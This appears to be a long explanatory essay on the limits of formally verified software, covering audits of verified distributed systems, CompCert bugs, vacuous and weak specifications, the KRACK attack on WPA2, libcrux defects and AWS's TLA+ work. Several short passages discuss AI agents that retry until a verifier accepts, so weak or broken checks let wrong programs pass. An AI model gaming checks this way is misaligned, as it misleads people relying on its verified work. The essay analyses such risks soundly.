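*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers, which follow a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages, to keep the copies consistent. Such protocols are hard to implement because messages can arrive late, twice or not at all, and a server can crash at any moment.

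The researchers read the code and specifications, and ran the systems with a tool that duplicated and reordered messages and made disk operations fail. They also checked whether bugs from one system, or from similar unverified systems, appeared in the others. In more than eight months they found 16 bugs:

| Where | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified layer: communication | 5 | A client can hide a second command inside the first |
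| Unverified layer: disk operations | 3 | A crash at the wrong moment loses stored data |
| Unverified layer: resource limits | 3 | A message is too large for the network to carry |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reports success after the prover crashes |
| Specifications | 2 | Nothing requires the server to ignore duplicate requests |
| Protocols | 0 | |

The paper's text refers to four bugs in verification tools but describes only three, and the total of 16 is correct if there are three.

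The unverified layer is the code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. In these systems it was typically only a few hundred lines long, but it had 11 bugs, nine of which could make servers crash or hang. Verdi, for example, saved a new copy of its state to disk after every 1,000 events. It erased the old copy before the new one was safely on the disk, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. The proof could not reveal this because it covered the protocol and assumed the disk code was correct. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs of this kind.

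One of the 11 bugs involved code generated from a verified function that lists the requests a lagging server has missed. The function calls itself once for each entry, so if a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory and crashed the server running it. The function's results were correct, but Verdi's proof did not cover memory use, just as seL4's specification does not cover time.

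The tool bugs could have undermined every proof in IronFleet. Its build tool stopped reading the verifier's output at the first summary line, which reported zero errors even if the prover had crashed. The crash message came later, so the tool missed it and would accept and build any program, even one that asserted something false. This happened in practice, because IronFleet's developers had packaged a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover could not start. A shortage of memory could have the same effect. An AI agent that works until the tool reports success would stop at this false report, even with no intention to cheat.

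Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, which is the best result for verification. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems. Of those 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have many more features and users, but they did search the verified systems specifically for protocol bugs.

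They attribute this to redundancy. A verified component can break a verified property only if the code has a bug and the specification or verifier has a fault that hides it, and people rarely make two matching mistakes by accident.

This protection may be weaker for an AI agent that keeps trying until a program passes. Suppose a specification excludes 99% of the wrong programs an agent might write. If 90% of the agent's attempts are right, only about one accepted program in 900 is wrong. If only 1% of the agent's attempts are right because the task is harder, and it retries until one passes, about half of the accepted programs are wrong. The specification excludes the same share of wrong programs in both cases, but on the harder task the agent submits many more of them for each right one.

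### Seven lines of IronFleet

IronFleet's specification error shows what such a program might look like. Suppose a client asks a server to add 1 to a counter and gets no reply. The client can't tell whether the request or the reply was lost, so it resends the request. To avoid adding 1 twice, each client numbers its requests and reuses the same number when it resends one. IronFleet's server can then recognise and ignore a request it has already carried out. Programmers call this "exactly-once" behaviour.

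Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines so that the server no longer ignored duplicate requests. The program still passed verification because the specification allowed the server to carry out the same request any number of times. They confirmed this by combining the specification with that of IronFleet's own counter application and proving that a single request could leave the counter at any value.

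The developers agreed that the specification did not cover exactly-once behaviour, but did not consider this a bug. They had known about it, and thought that an application running on IronFleet could remove duplicates itself. Their specification guaranteed linearizability, which means roughly that the servers together behave like a single machine that carries out operations one at a time. As they understood it, linearizability does not include exactly-once behaviour. They responded by adding a comment to the source code.

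Fonseca and colleagues still count it as a bug because applications generally expect this behaviour from such a library, though they admit they did not notice at first that the specification left it out. The developers had not broken any promise they meant to make, but a programmer might have read "linearizable" the other way and built a payment system that relied on the specification to rule out duplicates. The real server did remove duplicates, so no customer would have been charged twice in practice. The gap would matter only if somebody later rewrote the server and relied on the proof to catch mistakes.

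### What random testing found in CompCert

Three prototypes are a small sample, but compilers provide much more evidence because researchers can test them automatically. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's version gave a different output from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. The hard part was generating programs with only one correct output, because the C standard lists 191 kinds of operation whose results it leaves undefined.

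"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes more than 325 bugs reported over three years in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. GCC's developers rated 25 of the GCC bugs serious enough to block a release. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and compiled others incorrectly without warning.

One of the 11 was CompCert, which comes with a machine-checked proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the C program does. Csmith found six bugs that made CompCert produce wrong code, all in its unverified front end, which reads the program text and works out the type of each expression. One of them affected this line:

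return −1 <= (1 && *x*);

The part in brackets is either 0 or 1, and −1 is less than both, so the result should be 1. The program CompCert produced returned 0 because the front end had used the wrong kind of comparison, and the verified part then correctly compiled the wrong program. In response, the main developer extended the proof to cover these type conversions.

Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal specification of the target machine, a PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction has room for only a 16-bit number, which cannot be below −32,768, but CompCert sometimes gave it numbers such as −44,432. The specification left out this limit because CompCert's developers expected the assembler, the next program in the chain, to reject numbers that did not fit. The assembler did, so the error did not produce a wrong program.

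The researchers found bugs in the optimisation stages of every compiler they tested except CompCert. By early 2011, the version of CompCert under development was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find errors that produced wrong code, after about six years of processor time. Csmith was designed to test the optimisation stages especially hard, so this is strong evidence that the proof worked. But Csmith did not generate floating-point numbers, strings or recursive functions at that time, so the result is little evidence of how well CompCert handled them.

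*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) reviews what CompCert's users still have to trust. CompCert's proof depends on the proof assistant Rocq, in which people had found about one critical bug a year on average, including some that made it possible to prove false statements. Monniaux and Boulmé are not very worried, because a developer would have to trigger such a bug by accident, in a way that escaped both inspection and testing. Their argument is reasonable for people who want their compiler to work, but less reassuring for an agent that tries thousands of proofs and keeps whatever the checker accepts. Running the finished proof through a separate checker, as Lean's users can, would help.

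Users must also trust the formal definition of C, because the official standard is in English. CompCert once got a rule about variable names wrong. If a program had two arrays called *t*, one with three elements and one with four, CompCert could use the size of the wrong one. According to Monniaux and Boulmé, Gernot Heiser, seL4's lead designer, preferred to check the output of an ordinary compiler instead of using CompCert, because CompCert's proof and seL4's might assume slightly different versions of C and then could not be combined into one guarantee.

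### Checks that could not fail

Monniaux and Boulmé also describe how a typing mistake could make a proof worthless. A developer might mean to assume that some non-negative whole number is less than 10, but type "less than 0". No such number exists, so the assumption is a contradiction, from which the developer can prove any program correct. CompCert does not contain this mistake, and developers can guard against it by first proving that a suitable number exists.

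This would be a vacuous pass, like the one for the Tokeneer procedure that had no stated postcondition. Vacuous passes are common with properties of the form "whenever *A* happens, *B* is true", because such a property is true if *A* never happens. Suppose engineers check that a chip answers every request within ten clock cycles. If their model of the surrounding hardware never sends a request, the check passes even if the chip has no circuit for answering.

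The second specification error in the Fonseca audit was of this sort. A test program for Chapar reads a user's post and, if the post says "Uploaded", reads the photo that should come with it. It should then have reported a fault if the photo was missing, but it mistakenly checked whether the post was empty. It reached that check only if the post said "Uploaded", so it could never report a fault. Changing one word corrected it.

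In 1997 Beer and colleagues at IBM reported that in the first verification runs on a new hardware design, typically about 20% of the properties passed vacuously. These passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. The figure comes from one company's experience, but it suggests that nobody should rely on a first successful run without checking for vacuity.

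Vacuous passes can also go undetected until people are using the software. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) cites a verified smart contract, a program that manages money on a blockchain. In January 2022, the company Notional Finance found a flaw in the contract that made it possible to spend the same money twice. Part of the specification was vacuous, and the people who inspected it had not noticed.

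Tools can detect many of these cases. One method is to ask the model checker for an example in which *A* does happen. Another is to add a plainly false statement at the end of the proof and rerun the verifier. If the verifier accepts the statement, the assumptions contradict each other. If it rejects the statement, the assumptions are probably consistent, though the verifier may have missed a contradiction.

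### Breaking programs to test their specifications

A specification can be too weak without being vacuous. One way to check is to break the program, as Fonseca and colleagues did to IronFleet, and see whether it still verifies. This is mutation testing applied to a specification. Programmers have long used mutation testing to judge tests. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus, and counts how many of these mutants the tests reject.

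*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) does this for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It uses 40 kinds of change, ten of them derived from real corrections in public Dafny projects. The tool made 118,458 mutants from 794 programs, and on average a program's specification rejected 82% of its mutants.

Some mutants still verify because the change makes no difference to what the program does, so a surviving mutant does not always reveal a weak specification. The researchers spent eight hours examining 284 surviving mutants from 24 files by hand. Of these, 157 behaved exactly like the original, 77 revealed weak specifications and 50 were unclear. The 77 came from five specifications, or about one weak specification for every 241 lines of code. Four of the five were in programs that language models had written for an earlier study.

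In one of them, the program was supposed to return every element that two lists *a* and *b* have in common. Its specification was:

if *x* is in the result, then *x* is in *a* and in *b*

One specification for finding common elements required everything in the result to be a common element, but allowed common elements to be left out. A mutant missing the lines for adding elements therefore verified, even though it always returned an empty list. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" in the specification fixes this by requiring every common element to be in the result. Another specification, for inserting a value into a search tree, required the tree to stay in order but not to contain the new value, so a program that did nothing would have satisfied it.

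IronSpec mutates the specification instead of the program. It looks for a mutated specification that the program still satisfies and that is not simply weaker than the original. Suppose a sorting routine's specification requires each number to be less than or equal to the next, and IronSpec changes this to strictly less. The proof fails for a correct routine, because a list may contain the same number twice. If the proof succeeds, the routine never returns duplicates, and the developer should check whether it is dropping them.

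IronSpec has two other methods. One is a quick automatic check for results that the specification does not restrict or inputs that it does not mention. In the other, a developer tries to prove that the specification rules out a particular wrong answer, such as a sorting routine returning 42, 500 when given 42, 1, 500. With the weak specification that requires only an ordered output, this proof fails, and the developer can then prove that the specification allows the wrong answer.

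Goldweber and colleagues applied these methods to six verified open-source systems and found ten specification errors, at least one in each system. The quick check led to five, proofs about particular answers led to three, and mutation led to two. All ten could have let a dangerously wrong program pass. For example, a verified file server's specification allowed a program that always answered certain requests with an error, and an Amazon encryption library's specification allowed encryption that always produced a single zero byte. The researchers report that the actual code appeared correct in the five cases that the quick check led to.

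The three errors in QBFT, a blockchain protocol, were harder to see because they concealed each other. QBFT is supposed to work even if some of the participating computers are malicious, so its specification includes a model of what malicious computers can do. The model was too strict in one respect: it did not let them copy signatures out of certain messages and send them on. When the researchers removed this restriction, the safety proof failed, because the specification was too loose elsewhere. It let malicious computers propose blocks carrying signatures from honest computers that the malicious ones had never received, which should be impossible. The original proof had succeeded because the restriction prevented the attacks that this looseness would have allowed.

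These checks took little time compared with verification. Checking the file server took one to two hours, including the time needed to understand it. A full set of proofs about particular answers took up to several days for the larger systems. Of the 61 changed specifications that survived all the automatic filters, the researchers dismissed 13 as false alarms. Six systems are too few to show how common such errors are, and these methods cannot find every error. If the program and its specification contain the same mistake, changing either one may not expose it.

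### Proving that a specification is weak

A surviving mutant is only a hint, which somebody has to investigate. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, produce evidence that a machine can check. They call a specification strong if it allows exactly one result for every valid input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. To prove that a specification is weak, their tool supplies a second program that also verifies, and an input for which the two programs give different results. To prove that it is strong, the tool has to establish that any two allowed results are the same:

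if *Q*(*x*, *y*₁) and *Q*(*x*, *y*₂), then *y*₁ = *y*₂

Here *x* is a valid input, and *Q*(*x*, *y*) means that the postcondition allows the result *y*. A separate check verifies the original program, which confirms that the postcondition allows at least one result.

One program in the study calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. Its postcondition requires only that the answer be zero or more. The tool replaced the program with one that always returns 0, and the replacement passed verification. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462.

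Silva and colleagues applied this to 3,910 verified methods (small units of code) from two collections of benchmark problems. They proved 3,323 of the specifications (85%) weak and 587 strong. The tool did 91% of this automatically, and the rest needed extra work. Nearly all the methods came from a collection in which a language model had been asked to write one strong and one weak specification for each problem, so the 85% does not show how often professional specifications are weak.

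The labels that came with the benchmarks are more informative, because they show how well people and language models judge specifications. In the collection written by a language model, 359 single-method files were labeled "strong", but 252 of them (70%) had weak specifications. A few of the "strong" specifications that the researchers looked at had no postcondition at all. People labeled the other collection, and about a tenth of the specifications they called strong were weak. These were short, self-contained problems, so people would probably miss more in a specification the size of seL4's.

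A weak specification can still be correct. seL4's designers deliberately let their abstract specification allow any choice of the next thread, and a route planner could reasonably return any of several equally short routes. Strong specifications can also be wrong. One in the study allowed only one result for each input, but not the result the task description asked for. The TCAS rule for reversing an advisory also produced exactly one answer in every situation, including the wrong answer at Überlingen.

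People therefore still have to judge whether the specification matches what they want, but a proof of weakness makes this easier. A customer who could not assess a page of postconditions can see that a ladder whose only rung is at height 463 needs more rungs.

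## Wi-Fi and cryptographic code: proofs that left out the attack

The specification errors in IronFleet and similar systems did little harm in practice, but Wi-Fi equipment makers had a more serious problem. In 2005, researchers proved that WPA2, a protocol that encrypts Wi-Fi traffic, had two important security properties. In 2017, other researchers showed that an attacker could decrypt the traffic. The attack used a step that the proof left out, so it did not contradict the proof. Manufacturers had generally implemented that step as the Wi-Fi standard described it.

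### The handshake and the 2005 proof

When a laptop joins a network, it already shares a secret with the access point (usually a router). On a home network, this secret comes from the password. The two devices exchange four messages to turn it into a fresh key for the session:

1. The access point sends a random number.
2. The laptop chooses its own random number, calculates the session key from both numbers and the shared secret, and sends its number back.
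3. The access point calculates the same session key. It then sends, in encrypted form, a group key for messages meant for everyone on the network.
4. The laptop sends a confirmation and installs both keys, which means that it starts using them. The access point then installs the session key too.

*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) proved that only the laptop and the access point have the session key from this handshake, and that an attacker can get either device to complete the handshake only by faithfully passing on the other device's messages.

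The proof was written on paper, in a logic designed for protocols. Mitchell (2009), who co-wrote the proof, later listed "full formal proofs in this decade" among the things the logic was not meant to deliver. But checking every step by machine would not have helped, because the error was not in the reasoning.

### Installing the same key twice

After installing the session key, the laptop numbers its packets from zero and encrypts each one using the key and the packet's number. The cipher turns the key *k* and the number *n* into a stream of bits, *S*(*k*, *n*), and combines it with the message *m*:

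*c* = *m* ⊕ *S*(*k*, *n*)

The symbol ⊕ means that each bit of *m* flips wherever the stream has a 1. If two packets use the same key and the same number, the stream cancels out:

*c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂

An eavesdropper who can guess one of the messages can then work out the other. The designers knew this and included the numbering to prevent it.

The handshake also has to cope with lost messages. If the access point receives no confirmation, it sends message 3 again. The laptop then reinstalls the same key and restarts its packet numbering from zero. In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens showed in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that an attacker within range could cause this deliberately. The attack became known as KRACK.

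Both properties proved in 2005 still hold during the attack. The attacker never learns the session key, and both devices complete the handshake with genuine messages. According to Vanhoef and Piessens, the proofs missed the attack because they "do not model key installation". The missing requirement is short:

if a device installs *k* at time *t*₁ and at time *t*₂, then *t*₁ = *t*₂

Other researchers had proved the main encryption method secure, as long as no packet number repeats under the same key. Nobody had proved that the handshake prevented such repeats. Users could easily have overlooked this gap, because He and colleagues wrote that their proof held for "a variety of failure recovery strategies", and resending a lost message is a way of recovering from failure.

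Careful programming did not prevent the attack either. The original standard explained how to process the handshake messages but not when. A later amendment added a state diagram, in which a device that received message 3 again reinstalled the key. The standard also suggested clearing the key from memory after installing it. Some versions of the Wi-Fi software used on Linux and Android did so, and when message 3 arrived again, they installed an all-zero key. Vanhoef and Piessens estimated that 31.2% of Android phones had this fault.

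The proof may have delayed the discovery. According to a slide in *KRACKing WPA2 by Forcing Nonce Reuse* (Vanhoef, 2017), someone at Vanhoef's doctoral defence in 2016 asked whether WPA2 was really secure. The answer was that it seemed so, since it had gone 14 years without attacks and was "proven secure". Vanhoef and Piessens did not realise that the model failed to match reality until they read real code, and they worry that people audit implementations less once somebody has verified the protocol.

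### Models that include the attack

Vanhoef and Piessens proposed that a device install each session key only once. They used a model checker to prove that, with this change, a device always generates a new key between two installations, but warned that their model might not match real devices. A year later, in *Release the Kraken* (2018), they reported that attackers could still make devices reinstall the group key by exploiting a power-saving sleep mode. Their 2017 model had covered only the handshake, and they concluded that the whole standard needed formal modelling.

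Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, modelled much more of it, including the sleep mode, the group key and the encryption of packets. They identified three simplifications in the 2005 work, each of which would have hidden KRACK by itself:

- It did not consider the properties of the encryption that used the keys.
- It left out most of the counters, and assumed that the one it included always rises, which is not true of every device that follows the standard.
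- It treated each protocol as a straight line from the first message to the last, with no way back to an earlier step.

Adding the missing requirement would not have been enough because of the third simplification. In a straight-line model, message 3 arrives only once, so the requirement would have held in the model but not in real networks.

The new model assumes an attacker who controls the whole network and learns a key as soon as two different messages use it with the same number. Real attackers usually gain less, so the proof does not depend on how skilfully they exploit a repeated number. The analysis took about 70 lemmas, and a tool called Tamarin proved nearly all of them automatically in about two hours. With two corrections, Tamarin proved that the keys stay secret and the handshake authenticates both sides. When Cremers and colleagues left out the corrections, the model exhibited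 the KRACK attacks.

The first result is important because it shows that the check could fail. Breaking a program on purpose to see whether it then fails its specification serves the same purpose. However, Cremers and colleagues did not establish whether an attacker can make a device reinstall a group key and accept old group messages again, and their model does not cover timing leaks or mistakes in particular products.

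### What verified cryptographic code guarantees

A protocol also needs code for its ciphers and signatures. Such code suits formal specification well because, as with Intel's division, a published standard usually defines the right answer. Researchers commonly try to prove three things about it:

- Functional correctness is relative to a formal specification, which somebody has to write from the standard's text and formulas.
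- Memory safety means that the code never reads or writes memory it should not touch.
- Constant running time means that the time taken does not depend on secret data. Suppose a program checks a secret 16-byte code one byte at a time and stops at the first wrong byte. An attacker who can measure the time precisely can find each byte separately, in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of 2¹²⁸.

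The proofs assume that the usual trusted computing base is correct. The compiler is a particular problem because it can turn constant-time code into code whose running time depends on a secret. Proofs about the code also don't show that the algorithm in the standard is hard to break.

*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes the record of HACL*, a verified library whose code runs in Firefox and Linux. Its developers generated 135,000 lines of code from 245,000 lines of verified source and added 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years, they twice found errors in the specifications and had to change the code and proofs. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C, many of them on kinds of computer the developers had not tested. That C makes up little more than 1% of the running code, so the proofs seem to have removed most of the bugs users would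 otherwise have found. However, Bhargavan helped build HACL* and gives no exact count of the bugs.

### Thirteen defects in libcrux

libcrux is a newer library, written in Rust by Bhargavan's company Cryspen, which some of its critics' posts call CE Labs. Only parts of it are verified. In early 2026 Symbolic Software, a firm that audits cryptographic software, began publishing defects in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, the firm's paper on the subject, counts thirteen:

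| Defect | Where it was |
|---|---|
| Wrong results on some Arm processors | Unverified code |
| Byte-order bug that caused decryption failures in Signal, a messaging app | Unverified code |
| Missing check for an all-zero shared secret | Unverified code |
| Message counter that can return to zero | Unverified code |
| Signatures that others can alter without making them invalid | Unverified code |
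| Needless loss of randomness when generating keys | Unverified code |
| Crash on a malformed message | Unverified code |
| Signature check with a limit about twice too high | Unverified code |
| Missing limit on another part of a signature | Unverified code |
| Wrong rounding when decompressing numbers | Specification |
| Missing conversion step in encryption | Specification |
| Claim that 12-bit numbers fit in one bit | Proof's assumptions (a lemma accepted unchecked) |
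| Multiplication defined as squaring | Proof's assumptions (the model of processor instructions) |

Cryspen has acknowledged or fixed at least five of the nine defects in unverified code. Bhargavan admits introducing the one that gave wrong results on Arm processors. VulnCheck's public vulnerability record, *libcrux before 0.0.6 Cryptographic Implementation Bug Fixes* (2026), lists fixes for the loss of randomness and the crash. Cryspen fixed both signature checks in March, according to Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026). The counter fault, described in Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), resembles KRACK because the counter returns to zero after about 4.3 billion messages and repeats the same numbers under the same key.

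The rounding error is simple enough to check by hand. ML-KEM, a new standard for agreeing keys, stores some numbers in *d* bits and later expands them by multiplying by 3,329, dividing by 2^*d* and rounding. To round a division to the nearest whole number, a program adds half the divisor first, so the specification should have been:

(3,329*x* + 2^(*d* − 1)) / 2^*d*, rounded down

The specification added 1,664 instead, which is correct for the reverse operation. With *d* = 1 and *x* = 0, the result should have been 0, but it gave 832. The running code was right, as it was for the missing conversion step.

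A completed proof would have exposed this disagreement, as the seL4 proofs did many times. But Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reports that the build system accepted the relevant proofs without checking them, and that no script in the project switched on the full check. Cryspen's documentation still listed the modules as verified. Bhargavan writes that Cryspen accepts a change only after all the code passes verification. Both accounts can be true only if that routine verification skips these modules. The errors therefore tell us more about the risk of trusting a "verified" label than about what proofs can do. The argument for machine-checked specifications holds only if nobody runs a program the checker has not accepted, and libcrux's users were running code whose proofs nobody had fully checked.

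Checking every proof, however, would not have revealed the multiplication error. The specification defined the product of *x* and *y* as *x* × *x*, but hid this definition from the prover and supplied unproved statements about multiplication instead. Symbolic Software concludes that all proofs built on these statements are unsound. This may be too strong in practice, since the statements describe real multiplication and the prover never used the faulty definition. But the definition and the statements contradict each other, so a prover that used both could prove any claim, including false ones.

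In a reply dated 12 February, Bhargavan wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software published the first three specification and proof errors the same day. Bhargavan's statement is still defensible if "verified code" means only the program that runs, because none of the four errors changed what it did. Cryspen also promised clearer documentation and pointed out that libcrux was still a pre-release library. But Signal already relied on it and had roughly 40 million daily users, according to *Roughly one in twelve*, an article on where ML-KEM code is deployed.

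### How verified libraries compare with ordinary ones

Verified cryptography is now used in production in Firefox, Linux and Signal, and Amazon's key management service uses a partly verified implementation of ML-KEM. *Crux, a Precise Verifier for Rust and Other Languages* (2024) reports that a team from Galois and Amazon verified two of Amazon's production libraries without changing their code. PQShield's *Formally verifying AVX2 rejection sampling for ML-KEM* describes an implementation that is proved both correct and protected against timing attacks, yet is as fast as unverified code for the same processors.

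There is no good measurement comparing the defect rates of verified and ordinary libraries. Kovacs (2026) reports in *High-Severity Vulnerabilities Patched in OpenSSL, WolfSSL* that these two widely used ordinary libraries each had about a dozen vulnerabilities fixed in September 2026. That is far more than HACL*'s record would suggest for a single release, but the ordinary libraries also handle certificates and whole connections, and many more people look for faults in them. Close examination of libcrux revealed thirteen defects. Kobeissi found the same kinds of failure in Amazon's verified library, but also found that the two projects differed considerably in how well they documented what they had proved and whether they ran the proofs routinely.

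### What an adversary changes

Lost messages had probably been causing devices to reinstall keys by accident for years. Nobody noticed, because the connection kept working and usually nobody was exploiting the repeated numbers. The developers of the Linux software did find and fix the all-zero key before KRACK became public. But they considered only the accidental case, in which interference destroys a confirmation, so they did not treat the fix as an urgent security update or add it to older versions. Most Android 6.0 phones therefore kept the fault.

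The faulty signature limit in libcrux could have stayed hidden in the same way. In the smallest version of the signature scheme, a signature can contain values up to 131,072. The check should have rejected any value of 130,994 or more, but its limit was 262,066, so it could never reject anything. Honest signers never produce values in the forbidden range, so even a billion ordinary signatures would not have revealed the error. But someone could have deliberately created a signature that libcrux accepts and other software rejects.

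If a fault affects one input in 2⁶⁴, a program that handles a billion random inputs a second will meet it about once every 585 years, but an attacker who understands the fault may be able to construct the input immediately. The clean record of Line 14 is therefore good evidence about a railway, where faults arise mostly by accident, but much weaker evidence about software that people attack. Attackers can look for faults wherever a requirement was left unstated, even if ordinary use would rarely expose them.

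AI makes this search easier. In *AI meets Cryptography 1*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) report that their AI auditor found seven real bugs in Cloudflare's experimental cryptographic library. Defenders can use the same tools. AI also makes it practical to prove much more. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to connect the security guarantees of Signal's protocol to the machine code of its main implementation, so that the proof covers the program as well as a model of the protocol. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which Lean checked. The result still depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people have to trust. Lean would not detect a requirement missing from those lines, just as the 2005 proof did not account for key installation.

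## Amazon: partial specifications of large systems

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, deliberately leaves most of each system out of its formal specifications, because its systems are too large and change too often for anyone to specify completely. Since 2011 its engineers have specified selected designs, storage components and small libraries. They have published a fair amount about the bugs this found, and outsiders have checked some of the work.

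### Design models in TLA+

TLA+ is a language for describing a system as a set of variables and the steps that may change them. An engineer writes a model of the design, states the properties it should have, and runs TLC, a model checker that tries every order in which the steps can happen.

Suppose two programs, A and B, maintain the list of internet addresses at which customers reach a service. Each takes a numbered plan, checks that it is newer than the active plan, and then makes it active. B also deletes plans much older than its own when it has finished. At the start, plan 1 is active, A has plan 2 and B has plan 9. TLA+ describes a step by relating the current values to the next ones, which it marks with a prime. A's second step is roughly:

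*checked* ∧ 2 ∈ *plans* ∧ *active*′ = 2

If A's check has succeeded and plan 2 still exists, plan 2 becomes active. The invariant is that the active plan must exist:

*active* ∈ *plans*

A takes two steps and B takes three, so their steps can run in ten orders, eight of which are harmless. In the other two, A and B both check their plans while plan 1 is active. B makes plan 9 active. A then makes plan 2 active, because its check has already succeeded. B deletes plan 2 as out of date, which leaves the service with no addresses. TLC would report this sequence of steps. If each program checks and activates its plan in a single step, no order breaks the invariant.

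AWS's own models are much larger. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) reports that engineers had used TLA+ on ten large systems, and gives figures for six components. Some of the models are in PlusCal, a notation that is closer to ordinary code and is automatically translated into TLA+.

| Component | Lines in model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S3 (file storage): network algorithm | 804 | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
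| S3: redistribution of data | 645 | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB (database): replication | 939 | 3 bugs |
| EBS (virtual disks): volume management | 102 | 3 bugs |
| Lock manager: shared data structure | 223 | No bugs found, one missed |
| Lock manager: replication | 318 | 1 bug, and an optimisation confirmed as safe |

About 3,000 lines of models exposed ten bugs in the original designs. DynamoDB keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres, and Tim Rath, who designed its replication, had already tested it with simulated network faults and written informal proofs, which found several bugs. Rath then learned TLA+ and wrote the model in a couple of weeks. TLC, running on ten machines, found a sequence of failures and recoveries that could lose data. The shortest version had 35 steps, and design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed the bug.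 Even if only two things could happen at each step, there would be about 34 billion sequences of that length, too many to check by hand.

Engineers at all levels produced useful results within two to three weeks of starting to learn TLA+, some of them working in their spare time. This took far less effort than the seL4 proofs, but it also guarantees less, because TLC checks only the properties the engineer has stated, on a model with a fixed, fairly small number of servers. TLC missed the bug in the lock manager because nobody had used it to check liveness, the requirement that something eventually happens, such as every request receiving a reply.

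*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, the 2015 version of the paper, describes two further limits. The engineers knew of no feasible way to model self-reinforcing slowdowns. If a server pauses briefly, its clients may time out and resend their requests, which adds to the load and slows the server further, even though no step is a logical error. The engineers are also asked, more often than anything else, how they know the code matches the verified design, and they answer that "we do not know".

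### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

The example with plans 2 and 9 simplifies a real fault. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, programs called Enactors update DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the internet's address directory. On 19 October 2025, an unusually slow Enactor in the Northern Virginia region activated a very old plan just as another Enactor was deleting old plans. The second Enactor deleted the newly activated plan, which removed every address for the service's main entry point in the region. The automation could not repair the damage, and customers had trouble connecting for nearly three hours.

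Ten days later, *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker* (Younas, 2025) rebuilt a simplified version of the fault from AWS's public description. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (Demirbas, 2025) followed with a TLA+ version, starting from ChatGPT's translation of Younas's model. Both Younas and Demirbas knew which fault they were looking for, but a TLA+ model written before the outage would probably have exposed it too, if it had treated the check and the update as separate steps, because TLA+ allows any amount of time to pass between two steps unless the engineer rules it out.

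It is not clear that anyone had written a specification of the DNS automation. *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage*, a discussion among TLA+ users, quotes a 2022 Amazon paper saying that engineers had specified DynamoDB's core replication protocol. The DNS automation is a separate system, and it probably seemed less dangerous. In a talk transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team explains that the team considered it safe for several Enactors to work at once because they would all be doing the same work. They were, until one of them fell far behind. A team that specifies only the parts it considers risky can miss faults in parts it wrongly considers safe.

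The outage also included a kind of failure that the engineers could not model in 2015. When DynamoDB recovered, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had to renew its leases on them. It had so many to renew that leases expired before it could finish, and each expiry created more work. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart machines, and they needed about three hours to restore all the leases.

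In *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services*, Brooker and Desai (2025) say that failures that persist after their trigger is gone are among the most important causes of cloud outages. AWS now uses simulation to study these failures, sometimes reusing its TLA+ models, but the tools are at an early stage and the modelling takes a lot of effort.

### Connecting the models to running code

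TLA+ also proved harder to learn than the early reports suggested. Brooker and Desai write that many engineers struggled to become productive as AWS extended its use beyond the first teams. The early figure of two to three weeks to learn it came from people who had mostly chosen to do so, often because they had a difficult design to check. Use still grew, and AWS slides (2023) mention more than 100 TLA+ models in the company's code repositories.

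Since 2019 AWS has also been developing P, a language in which programmers describe a design as state machines that send each other messages. The S3 team used it when they changed the service so that a customer who saves a new version of a file and immediately reads it back always gets the new version. P exposed several design errors early. Engineers also modelled how the Aurora database commits a transaction, and found a safe way to reduce the communication from two network round trips to one and a half.

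Even a correct model doesn't reveal when somebody later changes the code without updating the model. In 2023 AWS built PObserve, a tool that checks whether the behaviour logged by running systems is allowed by the P specification. This makes the specification useful after the design stage, but PObserve can only check events that have happened and that the programmers chose to log. If a dangerous sequence of events has never occurred, PObserve can't detect that the code would handle it wrongly. Neither the 2015 paper nor Brooker and Desai report how often AWS's models and code have differed.

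### ShardStore: random tests against a simple model

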